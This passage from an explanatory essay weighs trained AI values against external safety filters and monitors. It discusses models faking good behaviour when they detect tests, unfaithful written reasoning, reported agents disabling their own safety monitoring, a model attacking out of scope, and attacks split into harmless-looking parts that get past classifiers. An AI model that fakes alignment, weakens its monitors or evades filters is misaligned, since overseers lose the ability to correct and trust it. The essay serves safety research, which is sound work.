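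But writing down a value doesn't put it into a model. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. In its own behavioural tests, the later GPT-5 models had compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s. Older models scored lower, but OpenAI expected some of that gap because it had changed the Spec since training them. A model can also know a rule and break it, as Mythos 5 did, or learn to argue that the rule doesn't apply, as Khursheed and colleagues found when later training rewarded harmful answers.

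### What filters cost

Supporters of trained values also argue that outside checks slow an agent down or distort what it does. Carlsmith points out that checking every action may be too expensive. Suppose a company checks a random 10% of an agent's actions, and a harmful plan takes three actions. The chance that the company checks none of them is 0.9³, or about 73%. Checking can also be so slow that the agent completes a harmful plan before anyone reacts.

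A filter that checks every action before the agent takes it avoids both problems, but only if it is fast, uses little compute, and can recognize a harmful plan from its individual steps. It can also cause harm. The fixed-rule insulin shield prevented low glucose but made patients' overall glucose control worse, and the prototype of Anthropic's classifiers blocked 44% of ordinary traffic.

These drawbacks can shrink quickly. A later version of the same classifiers was much cheaper to run and rarely refused requests in real traffic, but it covered a narrow set of dangers. The broader classifiers on Claude Fable 5 intervened far more often, partly because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions about software flaws. So a filter's drawbacks depend heavily on how easily it can separate harmful requests from legitimate ones.

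A filter can stop a bad action but usually can't supply a good one, and cheaper computing doesn't change that. The forecasting shield, for example, barely helped the insulin policy that had never learned to control glucose. Carlsmith adds that restricting an AI's options becomes harder as people ask it to do more. A developer can keep an AI away from nearly all dangerous situations by confining it to a few narrow tasks, but not if its work requires wide access to the outside world.

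### Carlsmith's four steps

A developer who relies on an AI's motives can't safely test the case that matters most. Giving the AI a real chance to take control would show whether it refuses, but if it didn't refuse, there might be no second attempt. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and divides the work of solving it into four steps:

1. Make the AI follow instructions in safe situations, where it has no real chance of escaping control.
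2. Make sure that it isn't faking good behaviour in those situations.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over between safe situations, until there is good reason to be confident about the dangerous ones it will meet.
4. Give it instructions that rule out escaping control.

To train an AI to follow instructions, developers have to judge accurately whether it has followed them. This is difficult when the work is too complicated for the person checking it, and a developer who unknowingly rewards a lie may teach the AI to lie. Even accurate judgment isn't always enough. Developers can recognize a successful jailbreak, but they haven't managed to train models that resist every jailbreak.

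Carlsmith considers faked good behavior the hardest problem. If a model behaves well in a kind of situation it wasn't trained on, developers would normally take this as evidence that it will behave well in other new situations. The evidence is much weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested and is waiting to misbehave until it isn't. Developers could stage a false opportunity to escape, but a capable model may realize it is a test, and models already recognize tests more often than they mention it. Training a model against a lie detector could also teach it to lie more skilfully. Carlsmith thinks it is safer to use the detector only to check the finished model, though repeated checking and retraining can eventually have the same effect.

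If the model isn't faking good behaviour, developers can learn a lot from ordinary experiments. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has never dealt with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Its developers want it never to press a button that would give it extra computing power, even though pressing it would help with most tasks. They can train it with other people, then test it with fans of other teams, such as the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills. If it leaves the button alone each time, they have little reason to expect it to behave differently with Dolphins fans.

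Kwon and colleagues ran this kind of test by giving their insulin policies new patients, and most of the policies performed noticeably worse. The method can therefore reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. But a real opportunity to seize power may differ from every safe test far more than one group of fans, or one patient, differs from another. Carlsmith doubts that there is any general way to rule out such surprises, especially while the AI's abilities are growing.

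He expects writing the instructions to be the easiest part, because the worst actions are so flagrant that ordinary instructions already forbid them. The replays of Mythos 5 are consistent with this. The model attacked even when it could identify the attack as out of scope, so clearer wording alone would not have fully solved the problem.

Carlsmith doesn't present the four steps as a solution, and thinks it quite possible that developers will fail. But he suggests that an AI's motives needn't resemble a person's to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a later essay in his series, compares AI motives with image classifiers, which make mistakes that people wouldn't but can still be reliable enough for practical use. The comparison is more reassuring about unfamiliar situations than about attacks, since an attacker can search for those mistakes.

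### A part that developers can test separately

Several of the researchers who switched filters off came to favour keeping them on. Könighofer and colleagues reached this view from experiments with the game Snake, and Kwon and colleagues from experiments with simulated patients. UK AISI takes a similar position, based on tests of language models.

Their position has a practical advantage, because a developer can inspect, test and replace a filter without changing the agent. Anyone can check by hand that the water-tank shield should stop the valve from opening above 93 litres. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 and restored public access to the model within three weeks of suspending it. A model's values, by contrast, are stored in the same weights as its other abilities, so a bank that fine-tunes a model for customer service can accidentally damage those values. Developers also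 have to judge the values mainly from the model's behaviour, which is poor evidence if the model might be faking them.

This argument is strongest for filters with exact rules. A guard model is a neural network, and its developers also judge it mainly from its behaviour. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of harmful requests when tested on public prompts, but only about a third of Young's new ones. Still, a guard has a narrower job than a chatbot, which should make it easier to test thoroughly and to replace.

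Behaviour can also reveal more about an AI than about a person. Carlsmith notes that developers can put the same model through a vast range of situations at computer speed, changing one detail at a time, and repeat the tests after each round of training. UK AISI did this on a small scale when it replayed the Mythos 5 attack with different facts in the summary. No employer can test a job applicant so thoroughly. Carlsmith thinks developers may soon have better reason to trust an AI of roughly human ability than a person with the same opportunity, but that this may still not be safe enough.

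As well as observing behaviour, developers can read a model's written reasoning or examine its activations. Carlsmith compares an AI with readable reasoning to a company that has to write its plans in memos. The memos help an inspector only if they describe what drives the company's decisions, and he notes that models' written reasoning is already often unfaithful.

Filters have a more basic weakness against very capable agents, because someone has to recognize a harmful plan to block it. Carlsmith worries about plans that no person could anticipate or would notice under way. Catching them would take a monitor with superhuman abilities, which people would then have to trust. Unless they could build it from weaker AIs they already trust, the filter's safety would depend on another AI's motives. A mild version of this problem already exists, since Cunningham and colleagues found attacks in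 which neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own.

### Two layers in numbers

Many researchers and companies recommend or use both trained constraints and external filters. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping a drone's filter even after training that penalizes corrections, and Anthropic puts classifiers around models that it also trains to refuse. Carlsmith makes the same point about an office worker who could embezzle money. The company relies on security, the law and social pressure to discourage theft, as well as on the worker's good character.

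The usual argument for layers is that failures multiply. Suppose safety training fails on 10% of harmful attempts and a filter misses 5%. If the failures are independent, both layers fail on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of attempts. But the 5% is an average over all attempts, including those that the training would have stopped anyway. The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(training fails) × P(filter misses, given that training fails)

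Out of 1,000 attempts, the training fails on 100 and the filter misses 50. The table shows how the result depends on how much these failures overlap.

| Attempts that defeat both layers, out of 1,000 | Share of the training's failures that the filter misses | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (independent failures) | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 20% | 2% |
| 50 (complete overlap) | 50% | 5% |

With complete overlap, the combined system fails as often as the filter would alone, so the training adds no protection. The difference grows when an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 10% chance of at least one success when the failure rate is 0.5%, and a 64% chance when it is 5%.

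Trained values and monitors are likely to share some failures. A request that hides its purpose well enough to get past a trained model is also likely to be hard for a guard model to catch, especially if both learned from similar examples. Attackers also look for requests that defeat both. The two can also fail together when they rely on the same information, such as readings from a shared sensor or the agent's own account of its actions.

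Anthropic's results suggest that the overlap can still be small. Among the attempts that Sharma and colleagues sampled from their human testers, 14% produced a harmful answer with safety training alone, and 0.5% did when the classifiers were also on. The classifiers therefore missed only about 4% of the attempts that defeated the training. For jailbreak methods left out of the classifiers' training, the figure was below 6%. The second layer thus added a lot of protection against those attacks, but proving that the layers fail independently would require knowing how often the classifiers missed the attempts that the training stopped. An attack designed around both layers might do much better.

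Developers can reduce the overlap between layers by giving them different information. Anthropic's probe and classifier worked well together because they tended to make different errors. Disconnecting a test from the internet reduces the overlap further because this protection doesn't depend on recognizing harm.

The calculation also treats the two failure rates as fixed, although one layer can change the other's rate. When tested without a filter, Yang and colleagues' robot did worse after training with one than after training with neither a filter nor a penalty. A developer who measures the training's failure rate and then continues training with a filter on should measure it again.

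### How far the robot results carry over

Most experiments that remove a filter used robots or game agents, whose violations are easier to define than those of language models. A collision has an exact definition, so a computer can count every collision and a designer can prove that a filter prevents them. Whether text is harmful often depends on who wants it and why, and reasonable people disagree about borderline cases. Researchers therefore rely on people or other models to judge the answers, and the judges' mistakes affect both the training and the test results.

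But language models that act as agents can also have exact rules. A developer can forbid any connection to an outside network, changes to certain files, or payments above a fixed sum. The robot results on filters probably apply best to these rules, including the warning that a guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. For example, Anthropic believed that some of its tests were offline, but a configuration error had left Claude connected.

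A robot also doesn't learn about its filter halfway through a task and decide what to do about it, though its policy can adapt to the filter during training. Language models can reason about a filter during a task. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two incidents in which its agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The robot studies don't estimate this risk, because their agents couldn't alter the filter. Developers of language agents have to protect the monitor from the agent as well as from the outside world.

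The ability to reason can help trained values too. After training on examples of advice to people with ethical dilemmas, Claude behaved better when it faced temptation itself. The robots learned only from rewards, penalties and examples of safe actions, so their failures in unfamiliar situations may understate what training can achieve in a language model. But reasoning can also undermine a rule, since a model that can apply a principle to a new case can also argue for an exception.

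The finding most likely to carry over is that agents come to depend on their filters. An agent gets little or no direct evidence about the consequences of an action that a filter always blocks, whether the action is a computer command or a turn in Snake. Latif and colleagues came closest to testing this in a language model, but they removed an instruction rather than a filter. A direct test would train a language agent behind a guard model, then count its harmful actions in a sealed environment with the guard on and off.
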